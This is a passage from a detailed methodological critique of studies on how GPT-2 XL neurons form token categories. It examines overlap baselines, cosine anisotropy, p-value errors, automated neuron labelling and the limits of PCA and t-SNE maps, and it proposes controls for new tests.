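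The paper also reports that 94.6% of these comparisons were significant in a binomial test. The test can't have used an expected share of one tenth, because a cluster of 16 tokens would then have an 18.5% chance of sharing none with the other cluster, so even a complete lack of overlap wouldn't be significant. An expected share of one half would fit the result, but there is no reason to expect two small clusters to share half their tokens.

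### Few shared tokens, but more than random lists share

The question of what to expect also arises with categorical selectivity, the finding that targets take few tokens from each precursor. Of the 64,000 pairs of neurons, 54,993 shared fewer than six core-tokens. Pichat and colleagues tested this against an expected 3,200 pairs, or 5%, so their null hypothesis was that 95% of pairs would share six or more.

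Two random lists of 100 tokens share far fewer. Each token on one list has a chance of 100 in 50,257 of being on the other, so the expected overlap is

100 × 100 / 50,257 ≈ 0.2 tokens

The chance that a random pair shares six or more is about five in a hundred million, so 64,000 random pairs would almost certainly include none. The group found 9,007 such pairs among connected neurons. This much overlap is surprising, and it is evidence for some relation between the neurons' lists. The group reported the same numbers as evidence that a target takes little from the list of the neuron it is connected to.

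Uniformly random lists, however, are too weak a baseline. Some tokens may appear on hundreds of neurons' lists and others on none, for instance because they never occurred in OpenAI's text excerpts. Any such unevenness would increase the overlap between unrelated neurons. If all the lists came from a pool of 5,000 equally likely tokens, two lists would share two tokens on average, and about 1,000 of the 64,000 pairs would share six or more. With a pool of somewhat under 3,000 tokens, the share of pairs with six or more tokens in common would reach the observed 14% even if the neurons were unrelated.

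OpenAI's data make it possible to calculate this effect exactly. Let f₀(t) be the fraction of layer-0 neurons that have token t on their list and f₁(t) the same fraction for layer 1. The average overlap across all pairs of neurons is then

Σ f₀(t) · f₁(t)

summed over the vocabulary. If every token were equally common on the lists, this would again come to 0.2. The formula gives only an average, though, and related tokens tend to arrive together. A neuron that responds to "claim" often responds to "claims" and "claimed" as well, so overlaps of six are more common than they would be if each token were independent. To find out how common, a researcher has to count them in real pairs of unconnected neurons. And if connected pairs still share more, the shared embedding remains a rival explanation.

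### Why a cosine of .4 can mean very little

The other statistics depend on cosine similarity. Language models' vectors don't spread evenly in all directions, so it is often wrong to read a cosine of 0 as "unrelated" and .4 or .5 as a substantial resemblance. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and one can measure it by averaging the cosines between randomly chosen tokens' vectors.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this average for each layer of GPT-2 small. It was roughly .6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where any two words looked almost identical. If random words have a similarity of .99, two uses of the same word with a similarity of .95 are less alike than unrelated words are, even though .95 would normally suggest that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore calculated a separate baseline for each layer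 and subtracted it from every similarity in that layer.

In some layers, only a few of the vector's dimensions cause the crowding. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, could measure how much each dimension adds. Across 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, one of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's last layer supplied 76% of the average similarity. They called the few dimensions that dominate the cosine "rogue dimensions". Setting these to zero in that layer barely changed the model's predictions. The best correction they tested was standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It brought similarities closer to human judgments of word pairs in nearly every layer. Subtracting only the mean also helped in most cases, as did comparing ranks instead of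 values.

The input embeddings, which Pichat's group used, behave differently from the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of .484 at the input of GPT-2 small, but the largest dimension contributed only about 5% of it. Removing the top five dimensions hardly changed the pairs' similarities relative to one another. Many dimensions contribute to the high average similarity, so deleting a few won't remove it.

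The baseline also depends on which tokens one samples. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, found an average cosine of .270 for GPT-2 small and .309 for GPT-2 medium over all pairs of tokens in the vocabulary. These averages count every token once, whereas a sample from running text repeats common words, which probably explains at least part of the difference from .484. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), the direction that word vectors share mainly encodes frequency, not meaning. Two lists of tokens can therefore differ in average cosine simply because one contains more common words.

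None of these baselines is for GPT-2 XL, and results from the smaller models don't automatically carry over. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022) tested 38 models and found strong anisotropy only in GPT-2 small and medium. The large and XL versions were much less anisotropic. This shows that not all models of this type end in a narrow cone, but it doesn't settle the baseline for Pichat's measurements, because the paper measured the vectors that models produce for the tokens of a text, not the input embeddings. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that models of the same family often arrange their token embeddings similarly, which is a reason to expect a clearly positive baseline in GPT-2 XL too.

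Anyone with the model's weights can settle the matter in a few minutes. If u₁ to u_N are the N token embeddings, each scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is

(|Σ uᵢ|² − N) / (N(N − 1))

This covers about 1.26 billion pairs without calculating each one. If the random level were close to GPT-2 medium's .309, the group's average of .399 for core-tokens would exceed it by only .09. A typical neuron's list would then be much less coherent than .399 suggests.

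### The same tokens at .4 and .9

The clipping paper's own results show why raw cosines mislead. The core-tokens had an average similarity of .399 with GPT-2 XL's embeddings and .892 with BERT's, although the choice of model doesn't change how alike the tokens are in meaning. The BERT vectors are probably not input embeddings, since Luisto's averages for those are .442 for the uncased base model and .141 for the cased one. An average near .9 suggests vectors from a later stage of the model, where crowding is often stronger.

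A simple model shows what crowding does to a difference between two cosines. Assume that every vector has length 1 and consists of a part common to all tokens and an individual part at right angles to it. If the common part has squared length b, and s is the similarity of two tokens' individual parts, their cosine is

cos = b + (1 − b)s

A large b raises all cosines and shrinks the differences between them. With b = .8, a difference of .2 in s becomes a difference of .04 in the cosine. One can remove this effect by dividing the gain from core-tokens to taken-tokens by the distance that remained between the core-tokens and 1:

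(cos_taken − cos_core) / (1 − cos_core)

In this model, the ratio is the same whatever b is.

| Embeddings | Taken-tokens | Core-tokens | Difference | Share of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | .537 | .399 | .138 | 23% |
| Alibaba | .681 | .585 | .096 | 23% |
| BERT | .907 | .892 | .015 | 14% |

Before the correction, BERT's difference is only a ninth of GPT-2 XL's. Afterwards it is about three fifths, and the first two sets of embeddings agree almost exactly. The recalculation supports the group's finding better than its own table does. But a common part can't explain why only 68% of the differences were positive with BERT, compared with 95% for GPT-2 XL, because it can shrink a difference but not reverse its sign. Rogue dimensions might explain this, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that one dimension can drive most of the variation in cosine in BERT's later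 layers.

The use of raw cosines is a bigger problem for the confluence result, in which 72.2% of the similarities between taken-clusters were below .5. That threshold is only the midpoint between 0 and 1. In a space where ordinary core-tokens have an average similarity of .892, nearly all the same pairs would be above .5, so the percentage depends mainly on the choice of embeddings.

One correction is to subtract the mean vector before calculating any cosine, as *Kronecker Embeddings* does. Another is to leave the vectors unchanged and replace cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that in crowded spaces, measures based on ranks or absolute differences do better than cosine because a few large coordinates can't dominate them. For GPT-2 XL's input embeddings, subtracting the mean is a sensible first step, and repeating the analysis with ranks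 is a useful check. A conclusion that changes between the two analyses probably reflects the geometry of the space more than the categories.

### What survives of the similarity results

The group's strongest finding is the higher similarity of taken-tokens. An even split is a reasonable null hypothesis here, because tokens drawn at random from a precursor's list would on average be as similar as the whole list, and d would be positive in about half of all cases. The group found that d was positive in 94.6% of cases, so the tokens that a precursor shares with a target are clearly not a random sample of its list.

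This still doesn't show that the shared tokens are similar because the neurons are connected. A token on two lists has to activate both neurons, and such tokens will usually resemble one another more than tokens that activate only one. Suppose that an unconnected neuron in layer 1 also responds to accusations. It might share "claim", "claims", "claimed", "allege", "alleged" and "allegedly" with neuron 3721, and these six would be very similar too. The group also considered only pairs of neurons with at least six shared tokens, which favors neurons that respond to the same family of words.

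The matched control is therefore a set of unconnected pairs that share equally many tokens. For a connected pair with eight taken-tokens, for example, a researcher would look for a layer-0 neuron that also shares eight tokens with the same target but has almost no connection to it. The tokens in both groups should have similar frequencies, and different forms of a word should count only once. If the connected pairs still show the larger difference, the connection is related to which tokens pass; otherwise, clipping is just a pattern found in any two overlapping lists.

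Confluence needs a different control, because both taken-clusters are parts of the same target's list. The control should compare two random parts of that list with the same sizes, whose expected similarity is the average for the whole list. The closest published figure is .42, which the group found for neighbouring core-tokens in layer 1. That figure covers all 6,400 neurons, while the confluence average of .453 covers only those with several large taken-clusters, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But if .42 is roughly right, most of the reported confluence comes from the clusters belonging to the same list, and phasing accounts for at most about .03.

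### Pairs that are not independent

The papers report very small p-values for these results. A p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, and it is reliable only if the observations the test counts are independent. Six taken-tokens produce 15 pairwise similarities, and 100 core-tokens produce 4,950. The Kruskal–Wallis test treats each similarity as an independent observation, but replacing one of the six tokens changes five of the 15 similarities together. The test therefore overstates the evidence, and the share of clusters it found significant, 81.3%, is probably too high.

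The comparisons are also not independent when the group adds up its results. The 138,367 comparisons for distancing come from 4,692 target neurons, or about 29 for each. A target with an unusual list affects all of its comparisons, and one precursor can serve several targets. The restructuring paper notes that a binomial test requires independent trials, but tokens such as "alleged" and "allegedly" are hardly independent. Permutation solves the problem within a neuron because it treats tokens as the units and redraws whole sets of them. Across neurons, one can resample each target neuron with all its comparisons.

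The chi-square tests have another peculiarity. For dispersion, the paper reports that 88.448% of 9,007 values were positive and gives a p-value of 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁴. One obtains this number by treating the percentage as a count out of 100:

(88.448 − 50)² / 50 + (11.552 − 50)² / 50 ≈ 59.1

With the actual counts, the statistic would be about 5,300 and the p-value too small for ordinary software to represent. The p-values for distancing also match a calculation that treats percentages as counts out of 100. The clipping paper lists one p-value as 1.77 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for a share of 92.54%. A count out of 100 gives 1.77 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the exponent probably has an extra digit. The p-value for confluence, 6.78 × 10⁻²¹³, fits neither method. A count out of 100 would give about 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the full count would give less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

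Using percentages as counts makes the results look less significant than the full counts would, so the mistake didn't help the paper's case. Correcting it would add little support, because even a very small p-value is only grounds for rejecting an even split, and nobody had a reason to expect one for dispersion and distancing.

### A recipe for a new test

Anyone repeating the study, or running a similar one on another pair of layers, can compare each statistic with five controls. Each control removes a different property of the real data.

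| Control | How to build it | What a higher real value then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Draw sets of the same size from the vocabulary, and separately from the neuron's own list | The tokens are not an arbitrary selection |
| Frequency-matched tokens | Replace each token with one that is about as common and has the same capitalisation and leading space | Frequency and spelling don't explain the result |
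| Unconnected neurons | Pair each target with layer-0 neurons whose connection weight is near zero | The result depends on the connection, or on something that goes with it |
| Shuffled weights | Shuffle each layer-1 neuron's input weights, run the texts again, and find new lists and precursors | The learned pattern of weights matters, not just their sizes |
| Untrained model | Repeat everything on a copy of GPT-2 XL with random starting weights | Training produced the result, not the architecture |

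The cosines in every row should be computed from the trained model's embeddings after subtracting the mean. An untrained model's own token embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, so using them would make the comparison uninformative about the lists.

The last two controls address the objection that priming, attention and phasing follow from the arithmetic of a weighted sum. When a neuron's weights are shuffled, its new precursors still contribute to its activation, so it should share some tokens with them. Training accounts only for the overlap beyond this amount.

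OpenAI's data also allow a quick check before any of this, because they list each neuron's most negative connections as well as its most positive ones. When a precursor with a negative weight fires, it lowers the target's activation. If direct connections determine which tokens pass, negatively connected pairs should share fewer tokens than unconnected pairs, and unconnected pairs fewer than positively connected ones. If strongly negative pairs share as many tokens as strongly positive ones, the direct connection can't be producing the overlap.

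The researcher should fix the cut-off of 100 tokens, the minimum of six and the choice of embeddings before looking at the results, and then repeat the analysis with other choices. For each control, the researcher should report the difference between the real and control values, with a range obtained by resampling target neurons. A reader can see how large the effect is from "Connected pairs share 2.1 more tokens than unconnected ones, with a range from 1.8 to 2.4" (invented figures), but not from a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴.

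## Naming a neuron's category from the tokens that activate it

A researcher can compute the similarity statistics from lists of tokens alone. Claiming that a neuron's category is "legal concepts" also requires a label, and whether that label is right depends on tokens that aren't on the neuron's list.

To label a neuron, researchers usually start by running the model on a large body of text and collecting the excerpts or tokens that activate the neuron most. A person or a language model proposes a label based on them. To test the label, a second person or model uses only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, and the researchers compare these predictions with the real activations. Pichat's group had GPT-4o sort and name each neuron's core-tokens but reported no predictions from those names, so its labels remain proposals.

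### How OpenAI labelled 307,200 neurons

The group's data come from a study in which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the whole procedure for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, OpenAI ran the model on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data. GPT-4 read a neuron's top five excerpts, with the activation listed next to each token, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then received only this explanation and predicted the activations on other excerpts. The score is the correlation

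r = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

where s stands for the predicted activations, a for the real ones, and σ for their standard deviations. It equals 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and it is close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Predictions that are all twice too high lose nothing.

Most neurons fire so rarely that a few random excerpts may contain no strong activation. OpenAI therefore also calculated scores on a mix of five top excerpts and five random ones.

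Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a more expensive measure, for which the correlation serves as a substitute. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and checks how far GPT-2 XL's output moves:

1 − E[D(simulated, original)] / E[D(mean, original)]

E is the average over texts, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. "Original" is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, "simulated" is the distribution when predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones, and "mean" is the distribution when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A label scores 1 if using the predictions leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average.

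OpenAI says that the vast majority of its explanations score poorly, though it found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least .8. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance (a correlation above about .71) for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure, GPT-4's explanations averaged .12 for randomly chosen neurons and .23 for neurons that OpenAI had scored above .35. They used a weaker model for the predictions, which probably explains part of the drop. Some drop is also expected whenever neurons are selected by a noisy score and measured again.

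Scores also fall with depth, and the thousand best-explained neurons lie mostly in the first few layers, with a spike in layer 1. Pichat's group therefore studies the layers where labels score best. But OpenAI says that most of its well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that even a high-scoring explanation may fail on other kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

### Changes to labels and scores since 2023

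Lee and colleagues later tried to improve the explanations by replacing OpenAI's long lists of activations with the plain text and a summary of the tokens that activated the neuron most. This raised the average score of GPT-3.5's explanations for random neurons from .096 to .125, but made no clear difference to GPT-4's.

Five of the authors also rated explanations while looking at the neurons' activations on OpenAI's website. They gave the explanations GPT-4 wrote with the original prompt an average of 4.37 out of 5. The neurons came from the group OpenAI had scored above .35, where the same kind of explanation reached a correlation of only .23. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but people evidently find a label convincing when they can see the activations it's meant to explain, even if it predicts activations on other text poorly.

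The website Neuronpedia, which publishes labels for many models, changed OpenAI's prompt in May 2025. The prompt now also includes the next tokens the neuron promotes, and it bans phrases such as "phrases related to". More capable labelling models may not agree with older ones. For one neuron in GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia lists "words that indicate personal names or locations" from GPT-4-turbo, while GPT-5's label mentions a particular NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score. Both could be partly right, and the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows for this by giving each unit several descriptions.

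Newer scoring methods take more account of weak activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, noticed that OpenAI's method favors broad labels. If a neuron fires on "stop" only in some contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still correlate highly with the neuron's activations. In EleutherAI's alternative, called detection, a model judges whether whole passages contain what the label describes. The test mixes passages from across the neuron's range of activations with 20 random passages that don't activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) combines detection with fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage match the label.

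Human judges are expensive and not very precise. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026), a study of vision models, used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per explanation. The expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20% to 25%.

Many newer language models have gated neurons, which multiply two values that can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions, so researchers have to inspect each one separately. GPT-2 doesn't have this difficulty because its neurons aren't gated.

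### Patterns that change with the text

The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a clear category that other text contradicts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched 624,712 sentences from four sources for those that most activated single neurons in BERT's last layer (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). "Neuron" here means one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, not a unit of an MLP.

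Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only one of these sources would have had a convincing label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the source.

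To see how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top sets and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. For random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers, both annotators found patterns in 82% of cases.

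BERT's geometry partly explains this. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near each other. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ between sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 27.0% of word–neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% in both, compared with about 6% expected if the patterns in the two sources were unrelated.

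OpenAI's excerpts come from web pages on many subjects, so they are more varied than a collection of Quora questions. Still, the result for random directions suggests a control for Pichat's labels. A researcher could form random mixtures of layer-1 neurons, find the 100 tokens that activate each mixture most, and give these lists to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o names them as readily as the lists from real neurons, a plausible name is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

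Lower activations often make a neuron's category even harder to name. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) inspected 128 units of vision models over their whole range of activation and found that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts. Earlier work, which considered the highest activations, had found this in only 31% of neurons. Some increase is inevitable, since more ranges give more chances to find an unrelated concept, but 31% understates how mixed these units are.

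### High scores and frequent errors

For *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with a score of at least .8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases covered by each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered it. With "hits" for the examples that the label covers and the neuron activates on, the two measures are

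precision = hits / all examples the label covers
recall = hits / all examples the neuron activates on

The average precision was .64 and the average recall was .50. On average, more than a third of the examples that fit a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the examples that did activate it did not fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday". It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

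The test counts any activation above zero. This can lower recall, because a label may describe the strong activations well and miss only the weak ones. But it makes high precision easier to reach, because even a faint response counts as a hit, so the precision of .64 is more worrying than the recall.

Among these neurons, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −.1 with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Huang and colleagues show why with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but carries the label "2000 and 2001". Half of this label is wrong. OpenAI's score reveals the error only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random excerpts, since the top excerpts all contain "2000". If a share n of excerpts contains "2001", the probability is

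1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

With one such excerpt in a thousand, the error stays hidden 99.5% of the time.

The labels were no better at identifying which neurons the model uses for a concept. Huang and colleagues chose sets of neurons for concepts such as verbs or locations, replaced their activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed to match. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, choosing neurons by OpenAI's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant tokens worked much better, and in the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So the concepts do affect the output through certain neurons, but the labels are poor at identifying them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to produce the expected output.

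### What averaging by token hides

Ranking tokens by average activation, as Pichat's group does, discards the context in which each token appears. Suppose a neuron's activation on "charge" is 4 in reports about trials and 0 in other texts. If one in ten occurrences of "charge" is in a trial report, its average is 0.4, and it ranks below any token with a steady activation of 0.5. A list of the top-ranked tokens can then leave out the token that activates the neuron most strongly.

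Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found that even the first layer of GPT-2 small has hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding text. In GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's team found neurons for similes by comparing neurons' actual activations with those predicted from the token alone. A list of top tokens can't properly describe a simile neuron, because "like" and "as" also occur in many sentences without a simile.

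Rare tokens cause the opposite problem. The 60,000 excerpts contain 3.84 million tokens, an average of about 76 per vocabulary entry, but most are common words. Unless OpenAI set a minimum count, a token that occurs only twice could reach the top 100 because of one unusual sentence.

A researcher can measure how much the averages leave out. The quantity

η² = variance between token averages / total variance

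is the share of a neuron's variation that the identity of the token explains, with each token weighted by how often it occurs. If it is close to 1, the list of core-tokens is a fair summary. If it is .2, most of the variation comes from context. To keep rare tokens from inflating the figure, one should calculate the averages on half of the text and check how well they predict the other half.

### Neuron 3555 and the doubled vowels

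Pichat and colleagues label the category of neuron 3555 in layer 0 "human-related categories". GPT-4o's clusters for this neuron include names, footwear and movement, headwear, and body parts. The neuron is one of the precursors of neuron 28 in layer 1, and the tokens the two share include "EE" and "oo". Pichat and colleagues call this shared set "repeated vowels & consonants", a label unrelated to humans.

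In the group's account, neuron 28 constructs a new sub-dimension that cuts across the clusters of its precursor, neuron 3555. Alternatively, the precursor's label may be wrong. "Foot", "boot", "hood" and "teeth" all contain a doubled vowel, so neuron 3555 may respond to spelling. Words for footwear, headwear and body parts may be on its list because many of them are spelled this way. This is only a guess, but if it is right, neuron 28 shares the most typical part of the category with its precursor, and no restructuring has taken place.

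Other labels, such as "linguistic elements", "lexical patterns" and "categorical data", are vague enough to fit almost any token, so no token on the list could show them to be wrong. When the shared tokens have a clear meaning, the later layer seems to have refined a vague category, but the vagueness may come entirely from the label.

### Whether a single neuron is worth naming

A label may be correct for a neuron that would not appear if the model were trained again from different random weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that started from different random weights. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a small number of families.

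If this also holds for GPT-2 XL, most of its neurons would have no close counterpart in a retrained copy. A category attributed to neuron 121 or 3555 would then apply to only one set of weights. The retrained model might well represent the same concept, but spread it differently over its neurons. General claims about how GPT-2 forms categories therefore need either statistics that hold across training runs or units that don't depend on individual neurons. Even a universal neuron may not represent a category of inputs, because some universal neurons switch off attention heads or make the next-token prediction more or less certain.

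OpenAI looked for better units by adjusting directions in activation space until explanations of those directions scored well. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of .718 for such directions in layer 10, compared with .147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because they were optimized for this score, but the gap is large. The search for sparse features also starts from the idea that directions may be better units than neurons.

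Another proposal keeps the neuron as the unit of analysis but divides its activations into ranges. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Haider and colleagues argue that different concepts occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range. They found that each concept's activations were distributed in a rough bell shape. In a sample of seven GPT-2 neurons that respond to several concepts, most of these distributions had distinct means and limited overlap. Pichat and colleagues, however, found that the clusters within a neuron overlap across its activation range. The studies measured different things, since Pichat's group considered only the average activations of the top 100 tokens and relied on GPT-4o's clusters.

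A range of activations isn't a reliable sign of a concept just because different concepts have different mean activations. If two equally common concepts have bell-shaped distributions whose means lie two standard deviations apart, the best cut-off still assigns 16% of cases to the wrong concept. At one standard deviation, it assigns 31% to the wrong one. The MLP adds the same output weights to the stream at every activation level, scaled up or down. For the model to use the ranges, a later block would have to treat a moderate amount of these weights differently from a large amount. Evidence for ranges in a neuron's inputs therefore doesn't show that the model uses them.

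Some recent work supports using neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a test of subject–verb agreement. In a task that requires finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the output. Transcoders are networks trained to imitate an MLP with sparse units, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the features they find are "neurons in disguise".

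*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a proposal by Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's labels, that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If so, some lists that look mixed may follow a rule that the labelling model failed to identify. But Arora and colleagues' evidence concerns groups of neurons that jointly carry out a task. A group of 100 neurons can control subject–verb agreement even if none of them has a category that fits a short label.

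### Checking a label

To test a label, a researcher should first write it as a rule that someone else can apply, such as "contains a doubled vowel" rather than the vaguer "related to vowels". The researcher should then test the rule on text that wasn't used to find the label, ideally including a different kind of text, such as novels if the label came from web pages.

After running the model on this text, the researcher sorts the tokens that activate the neuron into five activation ranges, each containing the same number of tokens. The basic test uses ten tokens from each range, shown in their sentences, and 50 tokens that don't activate the neuron. A person or language model that can't see the activations then marks every token the label fits.

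Random negatives are too easy, since hardly any label covers both "boot" and "Tuesday". The test therefore also needs near misses, which are tokens that fit one plausible rule but not another. For neuron 3555, they could look like this:

| | Human-related | Not human-related |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled vowel | foot, teeth, boot | moon, cheese, pool |
| No doubled vowel | hand, hat, uncle | river, table, cloud |

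The words in the left column should activate the neuron if the published label is right, and the words in the top row should activate it if it responds to spelling. Each word should appear in several sentences, because the result from a single sentence could be due to the context rather than the word.

Researchers should report what share of tokens the label covers in each activation range. If a label covers nine of ten tokens in the highest range but two of ten in the lowest, it describes only the neuron's strongest activations, and researchers should limit their claim to those.

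Precision needs a correction, because activating tokens are far more common in the test than in ordinary text. If p is the share of tokens in ordinary text that activate the neuron, h the share of these that the label covers, and f the share of non-activating tokens that it covers, then

precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a label covers 80% of the tokens that activate a neuron (h = .8) and 5% of the tokens that don't (f = .05). In a balanced test, with equal numbers of each, the label's precision is 94%, meaning that 94% of the tokens it covers activate the neuron. If the neuron fires on only 1% of ordinary tokens, the label's precision on ordinary text is 14%, because silent tokens are so common that 5% of them far outnumber 80% of the active ones.

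The same judge should also apply a label borrowed from another neuron, to show how well a wrong label does. With only 50 activating tokens, a label that covers 40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, so another label that covers 42 is not reliably better.

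## Reading maps, clusters and geometric shapes

A label describes only one neuron's list of tokens, so researchers often draw a map to see how categories relate to one another. GPT-2 XL represents each token with 1,600 numbers, which researchers reduce to two so that they can plot the token as a point. A cluster of animal words suggests that the model has a category of animals, but every such method discards most of the data, and some can produce clusters from noise.

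### What each method keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A PCA map usually shows the first two. Leaving out the other directions can't increase the distance between two points, so groups that are clearly apart on the map are also apart in the full space. Groups that overlap on the map may still differ in a direction it leaves out.

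A t-SNE map preserves neighbourhoods. For each pair of tokens, the method calculates pᵢⱼ, which is high if the tokens are close in the full space, and qᵢⱼ, which is high if they are close on the map. It then moves the points until

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

is as small as it can make it. Close neighbours that end up far apart add a lot to this sum, while distant tokens that end up side by side add little. Close neighbours therefore tend to stay together, but the gaps between islands, their sizes and the direction of the axes have no fixed meaning. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours each token has, and a low value can break pure noise into islands. Many implementations also start from random positions, so a second run may give a different map.

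Many clustering algorithms divide the tokens into as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contain distinct groups. The same is true of GPT-4o's clusters in Pichat's studies, since the researchers always asked for five.

### An axis made from the labels

The clipping paper uses PCA to examine how taken-tokens differ from left-tokens. For each pair of neurons, Pichat and colleagues made a table with one row for each of the precursor's 100 core-tokens and one column for each of the 1,600 embedding numbers. They added a "taken-token" column, which contains a 1 if the target neuron shares the token and a 0 if it doesn't, and a "left-token" column, which contains the reverse. They gave both columns extra weight, equal to 1% of the number of embedding variables, or 16. They state that this is meant to make the PCA produce an axis with taken-tokens at one end and left-tokens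 at the other.

Such an axis would appear even if someone drew lots to decide which tokens count as taken. PCA on standardised data gives every column a variance of 1. The two membership columns are mirror images, so they vary along a single direction. If each counts 16 times, that direction has a variance of 32. For comparison, if the 1,600 embedding columns were pure noise, the strongest direction among them would have a variance of about

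(√1600 + √100)² / 100 = 25

Assigning membership by lot would therefore produce the first axis of the map. Real embeddings have stronger directions than noise, which can make the membership axis second, as the authors wanted. In their first example, precursor 12 and target 816, the first axis accounts for 63% of the variance and the membership axis for 17%. The arrows for "taken" and "left" point in opposite directions because one column is always 1 minus the other.

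Pichat and colleagues base their conclusions on how the embedding variables line up with this axis. In the first example, 26% of the well-represented variables point towards the "taken" end and 74% towards the "left" end. Across the 950 pairs that passed a suitability check, the averages were 36% and 64%. The researchers infer that a target neuron selects a specific minority of the embedding dimensions, which is consistent with categorical selectivity.

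But an embedding variable that correlates positively with "taken" correlates negatively with "left" to exactly the same degree, so its sign alone determines which end it points to. That sign is arbitrary because one could reverse the sign of any of the 1,600 numbers throughout the model and adjust the weights to match, as with the rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe. The variable would then point to the other end, and the model would behave as before. The split between 36% and 64% therefore can't show how many dimensions a target neuron has selected.

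The links to the axis are also weak. The variables' average projection onto it was .065 at the taken end and .118 at the left end, or about .10 overall. The absolute correlation between two unrelated columns of 100 values averages about .08, so if the projections approximate correlations, they are close to what chance would produce. The authors instead interpret the weak values as a sign that the target neuron creatively recombines the embedding dimensions. Strong values would also have fitted their account, because they would have counted them as extraction.

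A PCA with 1,602 variables needs more than 16,000 tokens by the rule of thumb the paper cites, but this one had only 100. The researchers checked whether the data suited PCA with the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin coefficient, which compares the correlations between variables with those that remain after accounting for all other variables. They kept only pairs with a value above .5, and these averaged .501. For these reasons, they added a t-SNE study, which has fewer requirements.

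### Centroids in different quadrants

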